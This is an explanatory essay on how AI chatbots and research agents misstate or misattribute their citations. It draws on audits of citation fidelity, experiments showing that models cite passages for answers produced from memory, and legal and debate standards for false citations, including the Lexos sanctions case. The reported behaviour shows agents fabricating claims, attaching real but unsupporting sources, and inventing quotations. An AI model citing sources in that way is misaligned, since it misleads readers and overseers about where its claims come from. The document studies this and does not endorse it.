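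Overstatements were also much rarer than thin quotations. The judge found 54 among Claude Opus 5's claims (8.2%), 30 among GPT-5-mini's (5.3%) and 24 among GPT-5.4's (4.5%). Forty of Claude's 54 made a recommendation stronger than the source did. Claude still did worst, but the gap between it and the other models was far smaller than the gap in full support.

Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had an accurate quotation, which fully supported the claim in 55% of cases. Of the 7,049, 420 (6.0%) overstated a point in the quotation, two contradicted it, and 272 added a point for which the researchers found no evidence. Together these make up 9.8% of the claims, a better estimate of how often the models went beyond their sources than the 45% that lacked full support.

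## Citing a source that was not read or not used

A source can fully support a claim that came from somewhere else. Suppose a chatbot learned the invented trial's result during training. It writes from memory that the drug shortened hospital stays by two days in patients under 60, and cites the trial report, which is in its prompt. The citation passes every check described so far, but the chatbot might have written "two days" even if the report had given a different number.

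In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish "correct" citations from "faithful" ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. They call answering from memory and then finding a passage that seems to agree "post-rationalization". In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it has one document that contains this fact and another that only praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document would be correct, but it would be unfaithful if the model had answered from memory.

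| What the model did | Document it cited | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from the first document | The first | Yes | Yes |
| Answered from memory and found a document that agrees | The first | Yes | No |
| Answered from memory and found a document that mentions Berlin | The one on nightlife | No | No |

The cases in the top two rows produce identical text, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing the answer with its source. The case in the top row can't occur in systems that write first and search afterwards.

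### Clipping, borrowed cards and unopened cases

The National Speech & Debate Association bans clipping, which is falsely claiming to have read evidence aloud. A debater clips by highlighting a whole passage about a drug, skipping "but only in patients under 60" while speaking, and claiming to have read everything. The card itself may be flawless, but the debater has misstated what the judge heard.

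A debater who clips loses the round, and the judge should also give them zero speaker points, the individual score for speaking. Unlike distortion, clipping doesn't lead to disqualification. Opponents have to allege it during the round, and nobody can appeal the judge's decision. This is probably because the card doesn't show what the debater skipped, so officials would have nothing to examine later.

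The same rules count handbooks and shared files as original sources, so a debater may use a card without opening the article it came from. A full written citation must include the date someone accessed a web page, but it doesn't have to name that person.

Courts are nearly as tolerant of an unread source that turns out to be right. A lawyer's signature under Rule 11 certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, so citing an unopened case arguably violates the rule even if the case is on point. But in *Moore v. Keegan Management Company* (1996), the Ninth Circuit held that it could not sanction a lawyer for a well-founded complaint solely because the lawyer had failed to investigate. Judge O'Scannlain, dissenting in part, objected that this allowed lawyers to sue on "a hunch" that later proved correct. The Ninth Circuit (2023) has since repeated that a filing is frivolous only if it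 is both baseless and made without a reasonable inquiry.

These decisions concern complaints rather than citations, and other courts may be stricter. By analogy, though, a lawyer in that circuit who copies an accurate citation from a colleague's brief is unlikely to be sanctioned under Rule 11. Debate and the courts mostly do not punish people for citing a source they didn't rely on, as long as the citation is accurate.

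### Planting a name and changing a date

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command-R+, Cohere's model for answering from documents. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to a document that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again. In one case they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Weathers and cited the Nixon text along with two other documents.

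When an answer repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The researchers planted the phrases to provoke this mistake, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. The test also can't show where an answer came from, because the model may have learned about Weathers from a proper source in its prompt and added a citation to the Nixon text because the name matched.

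Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the origin of answers more directly. Their method has five steps:

1. Give a model a question and five passages from a search, and have it write an answer with citations.
2. Find a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. Replace that number everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
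4. Ask the question again.
5. Classify the claim. If the model now gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original number, it answered from memory.

If someone changed "two days" to "four days" in the drug report, a model that still answered "two days" would be using its memory. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither number.

In one example, the researchers changed a date to 1866 in passages about the Seljuk Empire, a medieval Turkish state. The model Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the altered passages. When the researchers changed the iPhone's launch year to 1967, the same model gave that year. The answer is wrong, but its citation correctly shows where the date came from.

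In the first version of the test, the researchers changed only the body of each passage, so a model could still read the true year in its title, such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Removing such leaks lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of claims from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They tested six open-weight models on 800 factual questions each. The table shows the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

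| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 (89%) | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 98% |

Most claims came from the passages, but when these models answered from memory, they attached a citation in 187 of 199 cases, about as often as when they used the passages. The presence of a citation therefore tells a reader almost nothing about where a claim came from. The differences between the models mean little, because each made so few claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-14B, 50 out of 56 is consistent with a true rate between about 79% and 95%. The two smallest models made only 6 and 27 claims from memory, and they often left out citations whether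 or not a claim came from the passages.

The share of claims from memory depends on how far the researchers moved the date. The table uses their default, a change of 18 to 40 years. The rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B with a change of two to five years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% with a change of more than a century. A model may read an absurd date and sensibly reject it, so the lower figures are better estimates of how often models ignore their passages. But even a sensible rejection misleads the reader if the model gives its own date without saying so and cites the passage for it.

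Qwen2.5-14B often handled the conflict better. About a quarter of its answers (140) gave the planted value but also included the true one and an objection to the source. One answer reported that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then added that the date could be an error in the information provided. The other five models produced six such answers in total.

All six models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Within the Qwen family, the rate of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, but the study doesn't show whether the trend continues beyond 14 billion parameters. Anyone who controls the passages could run the same test on a commercial model, because the test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

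### Why support checks miss the problem

Abbas and colleagues also tried four small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. These checkers did about as well as chance at telling whether a claim came from a model's memory or from the passages. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer.

That explanation fits ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually match, but it doesn't fit this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. The cited passage contained the stated number in none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of its cited claims from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checkers seem to have overlooked a changed date. The experiment therefore shows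 that some support checkers miss plain contradictions, and that even a perfect one can't identify the origin of a claim when the source and the model's memory agree.

### A separate decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values, called activations, from one run into the other. After each change they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence with a period:

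score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 meant that copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one fully restored the model's tendency to cite, and a score of 0 meant that it had no effect.

Whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document strongly affected whether the model cited it. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the word is the same in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They should have been among the most important if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there. This suggests the model was partly matching names, which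 would also explain why Command-R+ cited the Nixon text for Carl Weathers.

The researchers also strengthened, by 20%, the parts of the model that promoted citing. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening the parts that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

Answering and citing may be less separate on harder questions. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the same parts on questions that require several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so those parts probably do more than add citations. They also studied only one small model and didn't trace how it produces its answers. Their results make a separate decision to cite plausible but don't prove that it exists. Such a decision would help explain why the models in *Cited but Unused* cited passages equally often whether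 or not they had used them.

### Errors that travel with their citations

Hirsch and colleagues also traced how individual errors passed between the agents of Nvidia's AI-Q. A researcher agent wrote that infrastructure makes up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large public pension investors, and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. The agent cited an OECD report that didn't support these figures, which it had taken from other documents. The orchestrator then put the figures and the citation into the final report.

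A checker that compares the orchestrator's sentence with the researcher's note will find no mistake, because the figures and the citation match. Comparing the sentence with the OECD report would show that the report doesn't contain the figures, but not where they came from. The figures might still be right, in which case deleting them would be the wrong correction.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore work backwards from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. They check the sentence against what the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator copied its input faithfully, they check the agent that wrote the input in the same way, and continue until they find a mistake or reach an original document.

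In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and nearly all the rest with a researcher agent. Checking only the last step would have missed about 15% of the errors. In another system, MS-Agent, 47.4% of the errors began with the agent that drafted the report, before the orchestrator edited it.

Agents also pass on made-up claims. In another AI-Q report, a search tool's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would put its data on objects near the moon into shared databases. None of the summarized pages mentioned this. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the addresses of real articles, and the orchestrator included it with three links. In a third case, a researcher agent made up detailed commands for scheduling changes to a group of Google servers and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced them to a vague remark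 about scheduled limits, which readers would find harder to recognize as false than a command that doesn't work.

Larger models may also cite from memory. AI-Q's orchestrator, running GPT-5.2, cited a Japanese study of food safety for details that weren't in the notes it had received. Some of those details did appear on the cited page, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the subject. NotebookLM may also have drawn on memory when it credited the sentence from a referee's comment to a published article, since it was supposed to use only the articles it had been given. Neither case shows how common this is.

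### When the origin matters

How a chatbot arrived at its answer doesn't matter for a single claim that the reader checks against a reliable source. A patient who wants to know whether a drug works might reasonably not care, as long as the trial report supports the answer. Scholars often remember a finding first and look up the reference afterwards, and debate rules and courts rarely punish this. The argument for ignoring how the answer was produced is much weaker when sources change or when nobody checks them.

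Suppose the journal corrects the trial's result from two days to one, and a hospital replaces the old report in its chatbot's library. If the chatbot relies on memory instead of the report, it will still write "two days" but cite the corrected version. *Cited but Unused* in effect tests this situation, using false corrections. When these changed dates by only two to five years, the two Qwen models ignored the change in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. A hospital that had tested only whether the old report supported the chatbot's answers would not have detected this problem.

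Citing a source because it agrees with the model's answer can also give a reader too much confidence. Suppose a search returns five trials of the drug, and four found no change in hospital stays. If a model generates the two-day reduction from memory, it may cite only the fifth trial. The citation is correct, but the reader doesn't learn about the other four. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, a newsletter article, describes a 2025 experiment in which people trusted answers more if they had citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

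A reader can open a cited source and still miss an error. Al Kalbani and colleagues found such an error in an AI-written review of research on the Spanish plume. The review described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as do several of the articles it drew on. But the 1968 article that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked the description against one of the later articles would have found it fully supported. To find the mistake, the reader would have had to trace the description back to the 1968 article.

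Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or list "model memory" as a source. A chatbot could tell the patient that the two-day reduction came from memory and that the trial report agrees. But the system would first have to detect when a claim came from memory. The best methods Abbas and colleagues tried compare the model's predictions with and without the passages, but on every model, fewer than half of the claims these methods flagged had come from memory. The methods mostly detect whether the model could have answered without the passages, and a model that could have done so may still use them. Qwen2.5-7B could answer without the passages for 220 of its claims, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passage.

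## How often search and research systems misstate their sources

In most of the experiments on where a model's answers come from, researchers supplied the passages. A chatbot that searches the web has to find its own sources, so it can choose a poor page as well as misreport a good one. Several large audits have measured failure rates ranging from about one citation in eight to more than half. The range is wide partly because the audits define failure differently.

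### An audit of 761,495 citations

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built a dataset called CiteTrace from questions posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose 28 communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and home improvement, where good answers take expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answers. They took 400 questions from each, 11,200 in all, and put them to ten models with web search between 26 March and 9 April 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They asked the models for accurate, comprehensive answers but gave no instructions about citing.

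The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. A program downloaded as many of the cited pages as it could, which left 761,495 citations to check. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, then compared each page with the sentence or two that cited it and chose one of five labels. The examples below apply the labels to the invented drug trial.

| Label | Share of citations | Example of a claim citing the trial report |
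|---|---|---|
| Supported | 61.2% | In patients under 60, the drug shortened hospital stays by two days |
| Amplified | 7.1% | The drug shortened hospital stays by two days |
| Contradicted | 1.1% | The drug reduced deaths |
| Misattributed | 6.1% | In patients under 60, the drug shortened recovery at home by two days |
| Fabricated | 24.5% | The drug saves hospitals money |

"Fabricated" here means that the claim is missing from a real page, which is different from inventing a source or a quotation.

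Seo and colleagues count only the last two labels as fidelity failures, for a headline rate of 30.6%. They reason that with the other labels, a reader who opens the page will at least find the claim in some form. Under this definition, citing the trial for "The drug reduced deaths" isn't a failure, even though the claim reverses the finding. Counting every label except "supported" as a failure raises the rate to 38.8%. By Seo and colleagues' definition, the models' failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini.

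They also scored whether each source was a suitable kind for its subject. A personal blog gets the lowest mark on a medical topic but a good one on cooking. On this score 27.1% of citations failed, with a higher rate in medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than elsewhere (21.1%). Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. The pattern was reversed for Claude Haiku, with 30.1% of its sources unsuitable. A third score, for whether a source's purpose fitted the question, had a failure rate of 5.1%.

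The paper gives two figures for the share of users who encounter a misleading citation, "up to 96%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the introduction. The results support the higher figure only as a share of one model's answers, not of users. In the worst model, a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, 96.1% of answers had at least one citation that failed on fidelity, suitability or purpose. In the best model, Claude Haiku, 71.3% did. For fidelity alone, the range was 35.6% to 91.8%.

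### Missing text and invented claims

The program retrieved only 58.3% of the cited pages. It failed on 67.9% of forum pages, mostly because the sites block automated visitors, but on only 19.6% of news pages. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds, because forums and blogs are often unsuitable sources. That argument doesn't apply to fidelity, since there is no evidence that models misreport the missing pages more often. The loss of PDF and office files, which made up about a quarter of the missing pages, may even make the models' choice of sources look worse than it was, because many PDFs are research papers or official documents.

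The program could lose some of a retrieved page's text, because it kept at most 50,000 characters and converting a web page to plain text can garble its tables. If a claim came from the lost text, the judge would not find it and could label the claim "fabricated".

The judge also gave this label to a claim that follows from its source. Asked about the severity of Covid-19, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of infected people did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page doesn't contain "99.4%", but it estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths:

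1 − 921,000 / 146,600,000 = 99.4%

GPT-5 therefore calculated its figure correctly from the source. A lawyer would cite the page with *see*, the signal for a small inference. In another "fabricated" example, Grok correctly described the structure of an image-recognition model but cited a tutorial that doesn't give those details.

The providers are also harder to compare because Seo and colleagues selected the text to check differently. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, so the first sentence could lower the verdict even if only the second relied on the page. For Claude, they used the "cited_text" field from Anthropic's API. In Anthropic's feature for supplied documents, that text comes from the source, not from Claude. If web search works the same way, the judge was comparing each page with an extract from the same page, not with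 what Claude wrote about it.

One of the paper's examples fits this suspicion. In an answer about exercising after giving blood, the sentence credited to Claude matches a fitness company's blog almost word for word. Seo and colleagues treat the field as part of Claude's answer, and they may be right. If they are wrong, Claude's failure rates of 12% to 13% mostly measure lost text and errors by the judge.

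### Reports by research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. A claim failed the last check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge, also a language model, uncertain.

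For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of claims that the cited pages supported was much lower, from 38.9% for GPT-5 mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links worked and 93.7% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 47.7% of claims. A reader who clicked a link and glanced at the page would therefore miss most of the failures.

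Five models appear in both audits.

| Model | Fidelity failures in CiteTrace | Claims without support in research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 61.1% |

The models rank in almost the same order, but the failure rates for research reports are far higher. Some of the difference arises because Onweller and colleagues also count claims that contradict the page as failures. They also apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model's own commentary can count as a failed citation. Claude's lead in their audit doesn't depend on the disputed "cited_text" field, because the program extracted claims from the written report.

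The second audit may also have used fewer than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe. The percentages of questions for which a model produced a cited report include 83.3% and 16.7%, which match whole numbers of questions out of 30 but not out of 130.

In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions). As the limit rose, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The abstract gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", but it should be 42 percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's score fell by 79% and Claude's by 28%. They attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The results are also reported without counts, so a score of 80.0%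 could mean four claims out of five.

### Right answers with wrong sources

A chatbot can report a page faithfully and still give the wrong answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about BBC reports published that day. They scored only whether the answer was right, whereas the BBC journalists had looked for altered quotations. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.4%, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots weren't given answer options.

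Problems finding sources caused 71.5% of the 1,497 errors. In 32.7%, the chatbot had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. Chatbots that relied on the English sources got the question wrong, but a citation check would have found their answers fully supported. Only 1.5% of errors came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, though a model choosing from five options has little chance to do that.

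Chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in a question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most susceptible model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who misremembers an event and asks a chatbot for evidence may therefore get an answer that confirms the mistake.

CiteTrace includes the reverse case, a correct answer with bad citations. When asked how much vitamin A fish oil contains, all ten models reached the same conclusion. All three citations from GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed on fidelity, while none of the six from the two Claude models did. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a reader can't judge the citations by whether the answer is right.

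*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of medical answers. It tested seven models on 800 questions and produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something their sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

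According to a preprint of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one that the model had cited for something else. CiteTrace pairs each citation with its own sentence, so its similar overall rate, 30.6%, reflects a stricter test. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the models the relevant guideline sections, about 10% of claims went beyond their quotations. This suggests that having to find sources adds many failures, though the definitions differ here too.

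Legal research tools also search for real documents before answering. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools, according to UNC Law Library, but the tools have since changed. Two tests from 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?* and *Is this Citation on Point?*, examined citation-checking systems, so they don't show whether the research tools have improved.

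### Do more citations mean more errors?

Onweller and colleagues report that providers whose models cite more are less accurate. OpenAI's models produced the most citations, and 38.9% to 58.8% of their claims had support, compared with 51.8% to 76.8% for Anthropic's. Seo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with fidelity failures at 33.7% in answers with one to five citations and 28.2% in answers with 20 or more.

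Onweller and colleagues compared providers, while Seo and colleagues pooled the answers of all ten models and sorted them by number of citations. A faithful model that cites heavily supplies more of the answers in the high-citation groups, which lowers their failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer with a failure rate of 13.1%, while GPT-5 averaged 5.8 with a rate of 42.3%. The pooled failure rate could therefore fall as citations increase, even if every model became less faithful when it cited more.

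Comparing the two models from each provider removes some of this effect.

| Provider | Model that cited more | Failure rate | Model that cited less | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (12.7 per answer) | 13.1% | Claude Haiku 4.5 (5.3) | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini (6.4) | 44.9% | GPT-5 (5.8) | 42.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (12.7) | 33.1% | Gemini 3 Flash (7.2) | 30.0% |
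| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning (9.0) | 42.6% | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning (8.8) | 40.5% |
| Perplexity | Sonar (11.4) | 34.1% | Sonar Reasoning Pro (6.8) | 18.0% |

In all five pairs, the model that cited more also failed more, as Onweller and colleagues would expect. Most of the gaps are small, and the two Grok models cited almost equally often. Still, both findings can be true, because failures can fall as citations increase across the pooled answers yet rise within each provider.

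Neither finding shows that adding citations causes errors. GPT-5 mini had the lowest support of the 11 commercial models in the research reports, where it produced the most cited passages. It also had the worst fidelity in CiteTrace, where it was among the models that cited least, so its poor results must have some other cause. Suzgun and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a chatbot cited and how often it was right (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.54), but six chatbots are too few to rule one out. A better test would compare short and long lists of citations from the same model on the same questions. Seo and colleagues released their labels, so other researchers could at least repeat their comparison within each model.

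### How far to trust a model judge

All these audits used models to grade some of the results. The table shows how well these models agreed with people or with each other.

| Study | Grader | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Choosing one of five fidelity labels for 200 citations | 90.5% with the majority of three people (kappa 0.858) |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Deciding whether a source supports a statement, for 284 pairs | 88.0% with the majority of three doctors |
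| Suzgun and colleagues | Three large models | Marking 850 free answers against a known answer | All three models agreed on 94.7% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Three large models | Choosing one of eight causes for each of 1,497 errors | All three models agreed on 54.5% |

Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand but don't report how many they agreed with.

Models are good at deciding whether an answer matches a known one, but much less consistent at explaining why an answer is wrong. Model judges were nearly as consistent as humans when deciding whether a source supported a claim, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. But if the program failed to download the part of a page that contains a claim, both a person and a model reading the incomplete text would call the claim unsupported, so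 their agreement doesn't show that the page was downloaded in full.

Model judges also have known biases. Onweller and colleagues cite research showing that a judge can favor an answer because of its position in a list, its length, or the fact that the same model wrote it. The first two biases matter less when a judge examines one citation at a time. The third could have raised the scores of OpenAI's models in CiteTrace, where an OpenAI model was the judge, but those models had the worst fidelity scores.

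Ordinary mistakes are a bigger concern, especially for models that rarely fail. If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can correct the measured rate:

true failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

If the judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good citations, GPT-5 mini's measured failure rate of 44.9% would correspond to a true rate of 43.6%. Claude Haiku's 12.3% would correspond to 2.9%, because most of its apparent failures would be false alarms. The judge's error rates here are assumptions, but the example shows that an imperfect judge can hide large differences between good systems.

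### One bad citation in a document

Debate officials and courts don't average a person's citations. One invented quotation can cost a debater the round or bring sanctions on a lawyer, however accurate the others are. For a rule like this, the relevant figure is the share of documents with at least one violation. If each citation has the same chance *p* of breaking the rule, independently of the others, then for a document with *n* citations:

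share of documents with a violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per citation | 10 citations | 30 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

A system that fabricates 1% of its citations sounds reliable, but 63% of its reports with 100 citations would contain a fabrication.

Real citation errors aren't independent. A system that misunderstands a question or finds a bad page may get several citations wrong in the same answer, which leaves more of the other answers without errors. CiteTrace makes it possible to compare the formula with actual results.

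| Model | Fidelity failures per citation | Average citations per answer | Answers with a failure, by the formula | Answers with a failure, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 5.3 | 50% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 12.7 | 83% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 5.8 | 96% | 80.9% |

The formula overestimates the share of affected answers by 14 to 20 percentage points, partly because failures cluster and partly because it uses an average when answers vary in length. Even so, with a failure rate of about 13% per citation, well over half of Claude Sonnet's answers had at least one failure. Most of these failures wouldn't break a debate rule against fabrication, so the rate to put into the formula depends on the rule being applied.

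A report with 100 independent citations has a 95% chance of containing no violation if the violation rate per citation is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that reliable would require checking nearly 6,000 citations and finding no violations. A model judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag almost 60 of them even if all were sound, so people would still have to check those.

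## Who is at fault for a false citation

Counting false citations in an audit doesn't settle who should answer for them. Suppose a lawyer suing a hospital asks a chatbot about the invented drug. The chatbot presents "The drug halved the risk of death" as a quotation from the trial report, but the report doesn't contain that sentence. The lawyer pastes the quotation into a brief and files the brief without checking the quotation. Whether the lawyer is at fault depends on which standard applies.

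| Standard | What it asks | The unchecked quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Debate codes | Do the words appear in the source? | Violation |
| Rule 11 | Would a reasonable lawyer have filed this? | Violation |
| Duty of candor to the court | Did the lawyer know it was false? | No violation until the lawyer learns the truth |
| Libel of a public figure | Did the writer know it was false, or seriously doubt it? | No violation without some warning |

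In debate, fault does not depend on who made the error. The AFA's definitions of fabrication and distortion apply no matter who was responsible, and the NSDA holds debaters responsible for evidence others prepared.

A violation of Rule 11 requires carelessness, and even a sincere lawyer can be careless. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas asked whether a reasonable lawyer "would file such a document". A lawyer who checked nothing fails that test. It also doesn't matter whether AI wrote the text. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes a California appeals court as saying that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief".

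Federal courts disagree about whether sanctions require bad faith when the judge raises the problem, because the lawyer then has no chance to withdraw the filing first. The Kansas court applied the usual objective test but noted that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith in that situation. A careless lawyer might therefore avoid Rule 11 sanctions there. The lawyers in *Mata* were sanctioned because they kept defending the invented cases after their opponent had challenged them.

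The duty of candor covers only knowing falsehoods. In the Texas version, which Elrod quotes in *Fletcher*, a lawyer must not "knowingly" make a false statement of material fact or law to a court. The lawyer in the example believed the chatbot, so filing the brief did not break this rule, but defending the quotation after reading the trial report would break it.

Lawyers are generally immune from libel suits over their court filings, so libel law applies here only by analogy. Its test for statements about public figures is less strict than Rule 11. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to check is not reckless by itself. The writer must have had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, although obvious reasons to distrust an informant can be evidence of those doubts.

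### Five signatures

*Lexos* shows how a court divides the blame when several lawyers sign the same brief. Lexos, which holds patents on changing the cursor image on a website, was suing the retailer Overstock. Overstock asked the court to exclude testimony from Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Lexos's response contained eleven faulty items, including a case that doesn't exist, and part of the same material went into a second brief.

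The lawyer who drafted the response had twice used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. One prompt told it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favor, with case law. One resulting citation used *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to support the rule that an expert who used a partly wrong definition may still testify. In that case, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert testimony based on a wrong definition. Judge Julie Robinson also counted as an error a passage that stated the law correctly but attributed the Supreme Court's words to a lower court's opinion that doesn't contain them.

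Robinson found that all five signers had violated Rule 11, because the duty to check is "nondelegable". She then considered how much each was to blame.

| Signer | What he did before filing | What he told the court |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting lawyer | Used ChatGPT without telling the others, and didn't check its citations | Apologized and took all the blame, but claimed that about 95% of the brief was human work |
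| Lead lawyer | Read neither brief | His firm banned AI, and he had no reason to suspect the drafter |
| Senior colleague | Read neither brief and was abroad on the filing date | The same |
| Junior associate | Wrote other parts of the second brief and made small edits to the first | Nobody expected him to review a senior lawyer's cases |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs on the day they were due, but checked no citations | He had a duty to check and had failed |

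The drafter received the largest fine, $5,000, and the associate received none. The two lawyers who had read nothing paid $3,000 each, and local counsel paid $1,000. Local counsel had done more before filing and admitted more afterwards, so the fines don't show how much each counted, but Robinson wrote that the admission weighed heavily. The firm's ban on AI helped nobody, because it didn't bind a drafter from another firm or require anyone to check the citations.

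The false citations also harmed the client, Lexos. Robinson let it delete them but not replace them, which left its response with only three of the cases it had originally cited.

Local counsel are lawyers based near a court who file documents there for colleagues from elsewhere. Judges usually treat them more leniently than the lawyer who drafted the filing, but can still find them at fault. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

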